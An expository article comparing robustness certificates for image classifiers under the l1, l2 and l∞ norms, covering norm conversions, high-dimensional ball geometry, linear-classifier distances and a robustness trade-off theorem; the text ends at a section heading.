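# Comparing robustness certificates across the l1, l2 and l∞ norms

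## What a robustness certificate states

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as photographs into classes, gives the same answer for every input within a stated distance of a given one. Interest in such proofs grew because neural networks are vulnerable to small changes in their inputs. Someone with access to an image classifier can usually make it answer wrongly with a change too small for the eye to notice. Researchers call the altered images adversarial examples. Many defences against them looked strong until somebody built a better attack. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a failed attack shows only that this particular attack found nothing. A certificate rules out every attack within its distance, including those nobody has devised yet.

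Suppose a classifier labels a colour photograph "dog", and this label is certified at l2 radius 0.5. The photograph is 224 pixels by 224, so it consists of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel, each between 0 and 1. The certificate guarantees that the label will stay the same after any change to these numbers whose l2 length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) is below 0.5. Such a change could move one number by almost half its range, or 127 of the 255 steps in which image files usually store brightness. It could instead move a thousand numbers by about 4 steps each.

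The certificate covers only this photograph. It proves that the answer stays the same within the l2 limit of 0.5, but not that the answer is correct, so it would be just as valid if the classifier had wrongly answered "cat" from the start. Changes longer than 0.5 may or may not alter the answer. A change can also look slight to a person and still be long in l2. Brightening all 150,528 values by 0.01, which few people would notice, has a length of about 3.9, nearly eight times the limit.

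### Three ways to measure a change

A norm is a rule that turns a list of changes into a single length. If δ1, …, δd are the changes to the d values of an input, then the lp norm, in the standard definition that Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) give in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, is

‖δ‖p = (|δ1|^p + … + |δd|^p)^(1/p) for finite p ≥ 1, and ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δi|.

With p = 1 the formula adds up the absolute changes. With p = 2 it gives ordinary Euclidean length. The l∞ norm ignores everything except the largest single change. A grey image of only four pixels is enough to show how far the three can disagree:

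| Change to the four pixels | l1 | l2 | l∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An attacker limited to a length of 0.4 can make different changes under each norm. Under l1, the changes to all the pixels can total at most 0.4, so the attacker can change one pixel by 0.4 or all four by 0.1. On a large image, this total is too small to change many pixels noticeably, so the l1 attacker is most effective when making large changes to a few. Under l2, the sum of the squared changes, which engineers call energy, can be at most 0.16. Small changes add little to this sum, so the attacker can change all four pixels by 0.2. Under l∞, the attacker can change every pixel by 0.4 at once.

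An attacker who can change an input by at most εp, measured in the lp norm, can reach any point in an lp ball of radius εp around that input. For an input of two pixels, the l1 ball is a diamond, the l2 ball is a circle and the l∞ ball is a square, as Li, Xie and Li (2020) illustrate in their survey, *SoK*. At equal radius, the diamond fits inside the circle and the circle fits inside the square. A radius of 0.4 therefore describes a different threat in each norm, and the l∞ threat is by far the most severe.

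For this reason, experimenters rarely use the same radius in every norm. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019) uses radii of 1 in l1, 0.3 in l2 and 0.1 in l∞ on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Croce and Hein chose these radii so that no ball would lie inside another.

### Certified radius and certified accuracy

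The certified radius of an input is a distance within which a method has proved that the classifier's answer stays the same. Certified accuracy, which evaluates the classifier as a whole, is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and whose certified radius is at least a stated value in a stated norm.

In 2019 Cohen and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 49% at l2 radius 0.5 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Their classifier labelled 67% of unaltered photographs correctly, so about three quarters of the photographs it got right also had a certified radius of at least 0.5. With a classifier tuned separately for each radius, certified accuracy fell to 37% at radius 1, 19% at radius 2 and 12% at radius 3. Tuning for radius 3 also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs to 44%. Later work improved on these figures. The leaderboard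 that Li and colleagues compiled from papers published up to August 2022 lists 45% at radius 1.

A certified accuracy means little without its norm. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) also reports 49% on ImageNet, but at l1 radius 1 rather than l2 radius 0.5. Neither result implies the other. The l1 ball of radius 1 contains the change that takes a single value from black to white, which the l2 ball of radius 0.5 excludes. The l2 ball contains small changes spread across many values, whose l1 norm can be well over 100.

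One can nevertheless convert a certificate from one norm to another. A native certificate is computed directly for the norm in which it is reported, while a converted certificate is computed in another norm and then translated using an inequality between the two. The l2 length of a change never exceeds its l1 length, so an l2 certificate of radius 0.4 is also an l1 certificate of radius 0.4. Converting from l2 to l∞ gives a smaller radius. If each of four pixels changes by 0.2, the l2 length is 0.4, as the third row of the table shows, so the same certificate covers an l∞ radius of only 0.2. For an input with d values, the l∞ radius is the l2 radius divided by √d. For the photograph of the dog, an l2 radius of 0.5 becomes an l∞ radius of about 0.0013, a third of one brightness step.

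The distinction has practical consequences outside image recognition. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies a system that uses a language model to recognise attacks in network traffic. Its certificates are in l2, but its threat model lets an attacker shift each of a set of features by up to 0.05, which is an l∞ limit. An l2 radius of 0.05 does not cover all of these changes. The paper therefore multiplies 0.05 by the square root of the number of features and counts only the samples whose certified radius is at least that large. In one configuration on one dataset, 65% of samples met this requirement.

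A certificate converted from one norm to another is valid, but the inequality used to convert it must hold even for the least favourable change to the input. A small converted radius may therefore reflect the conversion more than any fragility of the classifier.

### Between the proof and the attack

Every correctly classified input has a true distance to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. Croce and Hein define this distance as the smallest lp norm of a change that makes another class score at least as high as the correct one, while keeping pixel values valid. The distance is usually infeasible to compute for large networks, but a certificate proves a lower bound on it, and a successful attack proves an upper bound. For example, if an image has a certified l2 radius of 0.5 and an attack finds a misclassified version at l2 distance 1.3, the true distance is between 0.5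 and 1.3.

An input that a method fails to certify may still be robust. Li and colleagues note that either an adversarial example exists or the method is too loose to prove that there is none. A complete method fails only when an adversarial example exists, but complete verification is NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm avoids exponential growth of the work in the worst case. In practice it has been confined to networks of moderate size. Incomplete methods replace the exact problem with an easier one whose answer is more pessimistic, by an amount that varies greatly. For linear programming, one of the tighter approximations, the survey reports a certified radius between a fifth and two thirds of what complete verification can prove. By contrast, Cohen and colleagues show that their l2 certificate equals the true distance for a linear classifier with two classes.

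Across a whole test set, certified accuracy is likewise a lower limit on the share of inputs that are truly robust, and accuracy under attack is an upper limit. In the traffic study the two were 16 to 32 percentage points apart. The paper attributes this gap to conservative statistics behind the certificates. They do account for some of it, but some may also come from the attacks. These were transfer attacks, devised against one model and tried on another, which are often weaker than attacks aimed directly at the target. One cannot tell from the gap alone which limit is closer to the true share. Researchers are still trying to narrow it by improving the certificates. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025), for example, derives a new certified radius and tighter confidence intervals.

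### Where certificates come from, and how sure they are

The certificates that matter most for comparing norms come from three families of methods. Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote of a base classifier over many noisy copies of the input and computes a radius from the size of the majority. Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, ranges or linear bounds that contain every output the network can produce for inputs in the ball. It certifies the input if the lowest possible score of the correct class exceeds the highest possible score of any other. Lipschitz networks have layers designed or trained so that a change to the input moves the output by at most a known multiple of the change's length. This multiple, called the Lipschitz constant, and the winning class's lead together determine a safe distance.

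Bound propagation and Lipschitz networks give deterministic certificates, so they never certify a radius that contains an adversarial example. Smoothing normally gives a certificate that holds with high probability. Nobody can calculate exactly how the base classifier votes over all possible noise, so smoothing estimates the vote from a sample, and an unlucky sample can make the majority look larger than it is. Cohen and colleagues drew 100,000 noisy copies of each image and kept the chance of a false certificate to at most 0.1%, a setting that *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) describes as typical.

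Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *LipNeXt* (2026), which works with deterministic Lipschitz certificates, argues that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical. It adds that smoothing needs thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network per image. The error rate has little effect on comparisons of certified accuracy, since a rate of 0.1% over a test set of 10,000 images means at most ten false certificates on average, or 0.1 percentage points. The objection to the error rate is stronger where a single failure would do serious harm.

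Two further qualifications are often overlooked. A smoothing certificate applies to the ideal vote over all possible noise, while a working system takes a much smaller sample and abstains when the result is close. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can sometimes make the system abstain most of the time. Deterministic proofs usually assume that the network calculates with exact numbers, but computers round. Li and colleagues cite two studies in which rounding errors made some complete verifiers unsound, a flaw that an adversary could exploit.

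### An order that reverses

Although these methods all report certified accuracy, a ranking in one norm does not carry over to another. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) compared networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A network trained for l∞ certificates had a certified accuracy of 6.0% at l2 radius 0.5, and a network trained for l2 certificates had 0% at l∞ radius 8/255.

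An older experiment by Croce and Hein has the complete set of figures. They took two networks for MNIST, both trained by a method of Eric Wong and Zico Kolter that optimises a provable bound on the network's errors. One training run had used the l∞ version of the bound and the other the l2 version. On unaltered digits the two were almost equally good, with errors of 1.2% and 1.1%. Under the two norms, on the first thousand test images, they came out as follows (certified accuracy is 100% minus the share of images that were misclassified or left without a certificate):

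| Network | Certified accuracy, l∞ radius 0.1 | Certified accuracy, l2 radius 0.3 | Error under attack, l2 radius 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for l∞ | 95.6% | 0% | 2.8% |
| Trained for l2 | 89.7% | 93.4% | 2.3% |

The first network scores six points higher than the second in l∞. However, it has no certificates in l2, while the second has certificates for more than 90% of images.

In l∞, the attacks produced errors of 4.4% for the first network and 10.3% for the second, exactly the shares that the proofs had left uncertified. These are therefore the true errors, and the first network is more robust in that norm. In l2, the best attacks raised the first network's error only to 2.8%, barely above the second network's 2.3%, but because its certified accuracy is 0%, its true error could lie anywhere between 2.8% and 100%. The l2 proofs were also weaker. For l∞, Croce and Hein could add a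 second verifier based on mixed-integer programming, an exact technique whose shortcuts work well only in that norm. For l2, they had to rely on Wong and Kolter's looser bound alone. The first network may have misclassified inputs close by in l2 that the attacks missed, or it may be about as robust there as the second and merely hard to certify.

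## How the l1, l2 and l∞ balls differ in high dimensions

Croce and Hein's first MNIST network could have l∞ certificates for most images and l2 certificates for none because neither ball contains the other. How much of one ball lies inside another depends on the two radii and the number of input values. Photographs have so many input values that the diamond, circle and square of the two-pixel picture are a poor guide to how the balls overlap.

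### How far one norm can exceed another

For any change δ to d values, and any p smaller than q, the standard inequalities between norms are

‖δ‖q ≤ ‖δ‖p ≤ d^(1/p − 1/q) · ‖δ‖q, with 1/∞ counted as 0.

For the three norms used here, this gives

- ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖2 ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞
- ‖δ‖2 ≤ ‖δ‖1 ≤ √d · ‖δ‖2
- ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖1 ≤ d · ‖δ‖∞

The left-hand inequalities follow from comparing squares. The sum of the squared changes includes the largest square, so the l2 length is at least the l∞ length. Squaring the l1 length gives the same sum plus products that cannot be negative, so the l1 length is at least the l2 length. All three lengths are equal when only one value changes.

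On the right, each of the d squares is at most the largest one, so their sum is at most d times the largest. Taking the square root gives the factor √d. The same factor between l1 and l2 comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and multiplying the two gives the factor d between l1 and l∞. These bounds are exact when every value changes by the same amount, up or down.

The two extreme cases also determine which balls fit inside which. The points of an l∞ ball farthest from its centre in l2 distance are its corners, where every value has moved by the full radius ε∞. These are ε∞√d from the centre, so an l2 ball needs at least that radius to cover the l∞ ball. Equivalently, the largest l∞ ball inside an l2 ball of radius ε2 has radius ε2/√d. The points of an l1 ball farthest from its centre in l2 distance are its tips, where a single value has moved by the full radius ε1. These are ε1 from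 the centre, so an l2 ball of the same radius covers the l1 ball.

The usual l∞ radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or 0.0314, which lets every value in an image move by up to eight brightness steps. An image has 3,072 values, so an l2 ball that covers this l∞ ball needs a radius √3,072 = 55.4 times as large, or 1.74. An l2 certificate of radius 0.5 implies an l∞ certificate of radius 0.5/55.4 = 0.0090, or about 2.3/255. It also implies an l1 certificate of radius 0.5.

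The gap widens as the number of pixels grows. For a photograph with 150,528 values, the square root of the dimension is 388, so the smallest l2 ball that covers the l∞ ball of radius 8/255 has a radius of 12.2. Each value can still change by at most 8/255, but there are 49 times as many values.

These factors hold for every perturbation δ, including those that would push pixel values outside the valid range. Pixel values in a valid image lie between 0 and 1, so each can change by at most 1. The square of each change is at most its size times the size of the largest change, so ‖δ‖2² ≤ ‖δ‖1 · ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖1 for valid images. An l2 certificate of radius 2 therefore covers every valid image within l1 distance 4, twice the distance the general inequality gives. This bound gives no improvement at l2 radii of 1 or less, including the radius of 0.5.

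### Why customary balls overlap without nesting

For p smaller than q, neither ball contains the other exactly when

εq < εp < d^(1/p − 1/q) · εq.

If εp is no larger than εq, the lp ball lies inside the lq ball. If εp reaches the upper limit, the lp ball contains the lq ball. Croce and Hein require εp to lie strictly between εq and the upper limit because otherwise robustness in the larger ball would imply robustness in the smaller one.

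The usual radii on CIFAR-10 satisfy it for every pair of norms. Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, give them as 12 in l1, 0.5 in l2 and 8/255 in l∞. The l1 radius would have to reach 96.4 to cover the l∞ ball and 27.7 to cover the l2 ball. The l2 radius would have to reach 1.74 to cover the l∞ ball. Simple changes to an image show how the three balls cross:

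| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | l1 | l2 | l∞ | Inside the ball of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 values by 0.03 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.03 | l1, l2 and l∞ |
| One value by 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.4 | l1 and l2 |
| One value by 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 | l1 only |
| Every value by 2/255 | 24.1 | 0.43 | 0.008 | l2 and l∞ |
| Every value by 2/255, except one by 0.2 | 24.3 | 0.48 | 0.2 | l2 only |
| Every value by 8/255 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 | l∞ only |

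All three balls share a centre, so they always have some small changes to the input in common. Each ball also contains changes that the other two exclude, and a classifier could fail on any of these.

### Volumes and equal-volume radii

Inclusion depends on the farthest points of a ball, which may be few. Volume measures the ball as a whole. Prochno, Thäle and Turchi (2018), in *Geometry of ℓ_p^n-balls*, credit Dirichlet with the exact formula for the volume of an lp ball, which for radius r is

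V = (2r · Γ(1 + 1/p))^d / Γ(1 + d/p).

A ball of radius r in d dimensions has volume (2r)^d for l∞, (r√π)^d / Γ(1 + d/2) for l2 and (2r)^d / d! for l1. The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to fractions, with Γ(1 + n) = n! for whole numbers n.

Volumes in 3,072 dimensions are awkward to compare directly, because enlarging a ball's radius by 1% multiplies its volume by 1.01^3072, or about 20 trillion. Comparing the radii that give equal volumes is more informative.

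Take the l∞ ball of radius ε = 8/255. Its volume is (2ε)^d, and the l1 ball matches it when (2r)^d / d! = (2ε)^d, which means r = ε · (d!)^(1/d). Stirling's approximation for factorials gives

(n!)^(1/n) ≈ (n/e) · (2πn)^(1/(2n)).

For n = 3,072 this is 1,130.1 × 1.0016 = 1,131.9. Multiplying by 0.03137 gives an l1 radius of 35.5.

For l2, setting the two volumes equal gives r = (2ε/√π) · (1536!)^(1/3072). Stirling's approximation gives (1536!)^(1/1536) ≈ 565.1 × 1.0030 = 566.8, and the square root of this is (1536!)^(1/3072) ≈ 23.81. Multiplying by 2ε/√π = 0.0354 gives an l2 radius of 0.84.

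For large d, Sonnleitner and Thäle (2023), in *A note on critical intersections of classical and Schatten p-balls*, give the d-th root of the lp unit ball's volume as approximately 2(ep)^(1/p) · Γ(1 + 1/p) / d^(1/p). This gives equal-volume radii of εd/e = 35.45 in l1 and ε√(2d/(πe)) = 0.8415 in l2, within 0.2% of the values above.

In high dimensions, an l2 ball with the same volume as an l∞ ball has about 48% of the radius it would need to contain the l∞ ball. For an l1 ball, the figure is about 37%. For a photograph with 150,528 values, an l∞ ball of radius 8/255 has the same volume as an l2 ball of radius 5.89 or an l1 ball of radius about 1,740.

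By this measure, the customary l∞ ball on CIFAR-10 is by far the largest of the three. The l2 radius of 0.5 is below 0.84, and volume grows with the 3,072nd power of the radius, so the l2 ball has only about 10^−697 of the l∞ ball's volume. Equal volume is one way to match radii, but not obviously the fairest.

### Where the volume lies

Suppose a point is drawn uniformly at random from the l∞ ball. Each value then changes by an independent random amount between −ε and ε. The expected absolute change is ε/2 and the expected squared change is ε²/3, which are the moments Prochno and colleagues list for this case. When d is large, the averages over all d values are almost always close to these expectations, so the l2 length of the change is close to ε√(d/3) and its l1 length is close to εd/2.

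On CIFAR-10, d/3 is 1,024, and its square root is 32. A random point of the l∞ ball of radius 8/255 therefore has an l2 length of about 1.004, with a standard deviation of only 0.008, and an l1 length of about 48.2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Nearly all the volume lies in a thin shell that is 32 times as far from the centre as the nearest point of the ball's surface and about 58% of the way to a corner. In this sense the volume is concentrated towards the corners, although hardly any of it lies at the corners themselves.

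The l2 ball with the same volume has radius 0.84, about twenty standard deviations short of the shell, so the two balls barely overlap. A Chernoff bound, a standard limit on the probability of unlikely sums, shows that the overlap is less than 10^−79 of either ball's volume. With two input values, it would be about 91%. *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (2020) proves that the overlapping fraction of equal-volume l2 and l∞ balls tends to zero as d grows.

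Sonnleitner and Thäle prove that, for every finite p, the fraction of the lp ball inside the l∞ ball tends to zero as the dimension d grows, even if the l∞ ball's radius is any fixed multiple of its equal-volume radius. To contain most of an l2 ball, the l∞ ball must be wider than its equal-volume size by a factor that grows in proportion to the square root of log d. Their formula gives a factor of about 1.9 at d = 3,072. This growth is needed because a random point of an l2 ball has a few coordinates much larger in magnitude than the rest, and the l∞ limit applies to each coordinate separately.

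As the dimension d grows, the share of the l1 ball inside an l2 ball tends to zero if the l2 ball's radius is less than about 1.075 times the radius at which the two balls have equal volume, and to one if it is greater. Gideon Schechtman and Michael Schmuckenschläger first established this fixed threshold, which Prochno and colleagues describe. Schechtman and Zinn had already shown, in *On the volume of the intersection of two L_p^n balls*, that if the l2 ball is t times a suitable reference size, the share of the l1 ball outside it is of order e^(−ct√d) for some constant c, once t is large enough. Below the threshold, the share inside also shrinks quickly. *Large deviations and the asymptotic geometry of Lorentz balls* (2026) proves exponential decay in the dimension for Lorentz balls, a family that extends the lp balls.

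At the customary CIFAR-10 radii, about 37% of the l1 ball of radius 12 and about a fifth of the l2 ball of radius 0.5 lie inside the l∞ ball. But almost none of the l∞ ball lies inside either of them, because a typical point in it has an l1 length of 48 and an l2 length of 1.

*Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies* infers from its theorem that full protection in l∞ need not give any protection against l2 attacks. That claim is too strong if it covers l2 attacks of every size, since protection at l∞ radius 8/255 guarantees protection at l2 radius 0.031. At the equal-volume radius of 0.84 the inference holds, but comparing volumes is unnecessary, because l∞ protection cannot guarantee l2 protection if even one point of the l2 ball lies outside the l∞ ball.

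Volume is also a poor guide to what attackers find, because they do not pick points at random. With Croce and Hein's MNIST radii of 1 in l1 and 0.1 in l∞, all but a fraction of about 10^−33 of the l1 ball's volume lies inside the l∞ ball. When Croce and Hein attacked normally trained models, however, none of the adversarial examples from the l1 attacks fell inside the l∞ ball, and none from the l∞ attacks fell inside the l1 ball. The l1 attacks succeeded in the tiny remainder of the l1 ball, where a few values change a lot, so protection within the l∞ ball need not stop them.

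### What a conversion costs

Conversion between any two of these norms is always valid, but its cost depends on the direction. Converting from l1 to l2, or from l2 to l∞, divides the radius by √d, and converting from l1 to l∞ divides it by d. In the opposite directions the radius stays the same. For certificates at the customary CIFAR-10 radii, the results are as follows:

| Native certificate | As an l1 radius | As an l2 radius | As an l∞ radius |
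|---|---|---|---|
| l1, radius 12 | 12 | 12/√d = 0.217 | 12/d = 1.0/255 |
| l2, radius 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5/√d = 2.3/255 |
| l∞, radius 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 8/255 |

Every converted radius in the table is smaller than the customary radius in its new norm, because none of the customary balls contains another.

The corners of the l∞ ball, which are a vanishing part of its volume, account for only a factor of about √3 of the √d, whatever the dimension. The remaining factor, √(d/3), applies to typical points too. The volume calculation shows that an l2 ball of radius 1.05 already contains all but a tiny fraction of the l∞ ball of radius 8/255. A certificate must also hold at the corners, which raises the required radius to 1.74.

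In published results, the cost of conversion rises quickly with the radius. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, collected l2 certificates from randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10 and converted them to l∞:

- At l∞ radius 2/255, which requires an l2 radius of only 0.43, the best converted result they found was a certified accuracy of 62.6%.
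- At 8/255, which requires 1.74, two smoothing methods reached 24% and 25.2%. Zhang and colleagues' own network, with native l∞ certificates, reached 40.06%.
- At 16/255, which requires 3.48, every smoothing method fell to 10%, the rate of guessing among ten classes.

The networks differed in design and training as well as in how they were certified, so the gap at 8/255 does not measure conversion loss alone.

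Conversions that leave the radius unchanged can still lose most of the certified volume. An l∞ certificate of 8/255 becomes an l2 certificate of 0.031, a sixteenth of the customary 0.5, and the l2 ball has about 10^−4390 of the l∞ ball's volume. The l∞ certificate alone cannot guarantee a larger l2 radius, because changing a single value by more than 8/255 gives a point outside the l∞ ball.

Adding an l1 certificate of radius 12 to the l∞ certificate raises the guaranteed l2 radius to 0.218, but the l1 certificate alone gives 0.217. Croce and Hein's exact formula for the largest l2 ball inside the union of the two balls confirms that the l∞ certificate adds little. For a linear classifier, however, the guarantee extends to the convex hull of the two balls, which contains a considerably larger l2 ball.

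## Why one classifier can be robust in one norm and fragile in another

For a linear classifier, one can calculate the exact distance in any lp norm to the nearest input that changes the classifier's answer, without a verifier or an attack. If that distance is large in one norm and small in another, the difference must come from the classifier itself.

### The distance to a flat boundary

A two-class linear classifier computes f(x) = w·x + b, where x is the input, w is a vector of weights and b is a constant, and picks a class by the sign of f(x). The margin is |f(x)|. The inputs where f(x) = 0 form a flat decision boundary.

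A change δ to the input alters the total by w·δ, so it can reach the boundary only if |w·δ| is at least as large as the margin. Hölder's inequality puts a ceiling on this quantity:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖q · ‖δ‖p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The lq norm here is the dual norm of lp. The l1 and l∞ norms are dual to each other, and l2 is its own dual. No change shorter than the margin divided by ‖w‖q can therefore reach the boundary. Some change always makes the two sides of the inequality equal, so the bound is exact:

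lp distance to the boundary = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖q.

Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018) derive the formula this way in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*. With more than two classes, one divides the winning class's lead over each rival by the dual norm of the difference between the two classes' weights and takes the smallest result.

The smallest successful change explains why the dual norm appears. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives this change for every norm, citing a 1997 result by Melachrinoudis. An l∞ attacker moves every value by the same amount, each in the harmful direction, so all the weights count, and the sum of their absolute values is the l1 norm. An l2 attacker moves each value in proportion to its weight. An l1 attacker can do no better than put the whole change on the value with the largest weight, so only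 that weight matters.

The formula omits the limits on pixel values. If the shortest change would push a pixel below 0 or above 1, the nearest valid image across the boundary may be farther away.

### Two classifiers with the same margin

Suppose two linear classifiers for CIFAR-10 images, which have d = 3,072 input values, both have a margin of 1 on the same image. Classifier A gives every value a weight of 1/√d, or about 0.018. Classifier B gives one value a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0.

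| Norm | Distance for A (all values) | Distance for B (one value) |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | 1 / 0.018 = 55.4 | 1 |
| l2 | 1 / 1 = 1 | 1 |
| l∞ | 1 / 55.4 = 0.018 | 1 |

The two classifiers are equally robust in l2, but B is 55 times as robust as A in l∞, and A is 55 times as robust as B in l1. At the customary radii of 12 in l1, 0.5 in l2 and 8/255 (0.031) in l∞, A is robust in l1 and l2 but not in l∞, while B is robust in l2 and l∞ but not in l1. An attacker can change A's answer by shifting every value by less than five brightness steps, but to change B's answer must move the one pixel value B depends on across the full range from black to white.

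These are true distances, so no improvement in proof technique could remove the reversal. The example also shows how much a converted certificate can understate robustness. By itself, an l2 distance of 1 guarantees only an l∞ radius of 0.018 and an l1 radius of 1 for each classifier. The l∞ figure is exact for A and the l1 figure is exact for B, but the other figure is 55 times too small in each case.

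A linear classifier need not be fragile in either norm. If A had a margin of 2 instead of 1, its distances would exceed all three customary radii. However, the l1 distance multiplied by the l∞ distance cannot exceed the square of the l2 distance, because the inequality ‖w‖2² ≤ ‖w‖1 · ‖w‖∞ holds for weights as well as pixel changes. A linear classifier that is robust at 12 in l1 and 8/255 in l∞ must therefore have an l2 distance of at least 0.61. This bound matches the radius of the l2 ball that Croce and Hein fit inside the convex hull of the l1 and l∞ balls.

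Most weight vectors resemble A more than B. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) derives high-dimensional limits for the norms of a weight vector that points in a random direction. Under these limits, an l2 distance of 1 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to an l∞ distance of about 0.023, close to A's, and an l1 distance of about 14.

Training can push the weights towards either extreme. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) gives a rule for data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. Among linear classifiers with a margin of at least 1 on every training example, the most robust in a given norm is the one whose weights have the smallest dual norm. For l∞ robustness, this means minimising the sum of the absolute weights, which tends to leave many at zero, as in B. For l1 robustness, it means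 minimising the largest absolute weight, which favours an even spread, as in A.

### Networks that are linear in pieces

Most image classifiers are nonlinear, but many are made of linear pieces. Each hidden unit in a ReLU network passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the network computes a linear function of the image. Images that share the same pattern of states form a linear region, and each hidden unit contributes one flat surface that may form part of the region's border.

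Croce and colleagues apply the distance formula to both kinds of surface. Inside the region around an image x, the input to hidden unit j is a linear function vj·x + aj, and the score fs of each class s is a linear function with weights vs. If c is the winning class, the two distances are

- to the region's border: dB = the smallest |vj·x + aj| / ‖vj‖q over all hidden units j
- to the decision boundary: dD = the smallest (fc(x) − fs(x)) / ‖vc − vs‖q over all other classes s

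If dD is no larger than dB, no unit switches before the nearest point of the decision boundary, so dD is the exact distance (again ignoring the limits on pixel values). If dB is smaller, dD may be the distance to a boundary that the network does not have, because the linear function changes at the border of the linear region. The method then certifies only the radius dB, and the true distance may be much larger.

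Which case applies can depend on the norm, so the same method, applied to the same network and image, can be exact in one norm and possibly very loose in another. Suppose the winning class leads its closest rival by 1, and its weights minus the rival's equal the weights of classifier A. Suppose also that the nearest border in every norm belongs to a unit that responds to a single pixel value and switches when this value changes by 0.5. Then dB is 0.5 in all three norms, while dD is 0.018 in l∞, 1 in l2 and 55.4 in l1. The method gives the exact distance in l∞. In l2 and l1 it certifies only 0.5, and the boundary may be much farther away.

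Croce and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no meaningful guarantee for normally trained networks, because the linear regions of these networks are too small. They therefore trained networks to have wider regions as well as larger margins. This let them calculate exact distances for up to 99% of test images, depending on the dataset. Even so, their lower bounds were slightly weaker than those of two existing verifiers, which use dual norms differently.

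The linear analysis can remain useful beyond a single region if the decision boundary is nearly flat. Franceschi and colleagues show that in this case the gradient of the network's output at the nearest boundary point replaces the weight vector. They also computed adversarial examples for VGG-19, a large image classifier, under several norms. The changes spread over all the pixels as p grew and narrowed to a few pixels as p approached 1, as the formula for linear classifiers suggests. However, their evidence that boundaries are flat comes from random directions, so it may not hold for the directions an attacker chooses.

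### Tramèr and Boneh's trade-off theorem

Classifiers A and B show only that one linear classifier can be robust where another is fragile. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that for some data no classifier, even a non-linear one, can be robust in both norms.

Their data distribution, which they took from earlier work by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues, has two equally likely labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has d + 1 features:

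- x0 equals y with probability p0, which is at least one half, and −y otherwise.
- x1, …, xd are independent normal variables with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for some positive constant α.

The feature x0 is a strong clue to the label. Each of the others is almost pure noise, but their sum is informative because there are so many of them. With α = 2, for instance, the sign of the sum gives the right label 97.7% of the time.

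By the theorem, every classifier's error rates under the best l∞ attack of radius 2η and the best l1 attack of radius 2 average at least one half. A classifier that always predicts +1 also has an average error rate of one half.

Two simple classifiers, closely related to B and A, are each robust in one norm and fragile in the other. Let d be 3,072, α be 2 and p0 be 97.7%, so that the l∞ radius is 0.072. A classifier that looks only at x0 keeps its accuracy of 97.7% under l∞ attack, because a change of 0.072 cannot reverse a feature whose value is 1 or −1. Its accuracy falls to zero under l1 attack. A classifier that uses the sum of the other features keeps about 97.5% accuracy under l1 attack, because a total change of 2 hardly affects a sum that averages 111. Its accuracy drops to 2.3% under l∞ attack, which shifts every feature by 0.072.

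The proof compares one l∞ attack with one l1 attack. The l∞ attacker shifts x1, …, xd by 2η against the label, which gives them the distribution they would have under the opposite label. The l1 attacker reverses the sign of x0. An input with label +1 after the l∞ attack then has the same distribution as an input with label −1 after the l1 attack. In both, x0 points to +1 and the other features point to −1. Any answer that is correct for one is therefore wrong for the other, and the same holds with the labels exchanged. The classifier's accuracies under these two attacks therefore add up to 100%, and stronger attacks can only lower the total.

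Tramèr and Boneh extend the argument to other pairs of dual norms, lp and lq with p below 2. It does not apply to l2, which is its own dual and is the norm in which A and B tied. For l2 and l∞, they credit Marc Khoury and Dylan Hadfield-Menell with showing a trade-off earlier, on data from two concentric spheres.

The result depends on the radii. For the same distribution, with α = 2, p0 = 97.7% and d of at least 200, Tramèr and Boneh show that a classifier can be correct on at least 65% of inputs when the attacker can choose either an l∞ change of 3/√d or an l1 change of 3. The l∞ radius is 25% smaller than in the theorem, and the l1 radius is 50% larger. The classifier adds three times the sign of x0 to a weighted sum of the other features. Because only the sign of x0 matters, an l1 attacker who has flipped it gains nothing by changing x0 further and must use the rest of the change on the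 other features, where it has little effect. No linear classifier can match this, because it would also have to withstand mixtures of the two attacks, and one such mixture removes all information about the label.

### From the theorem to real images

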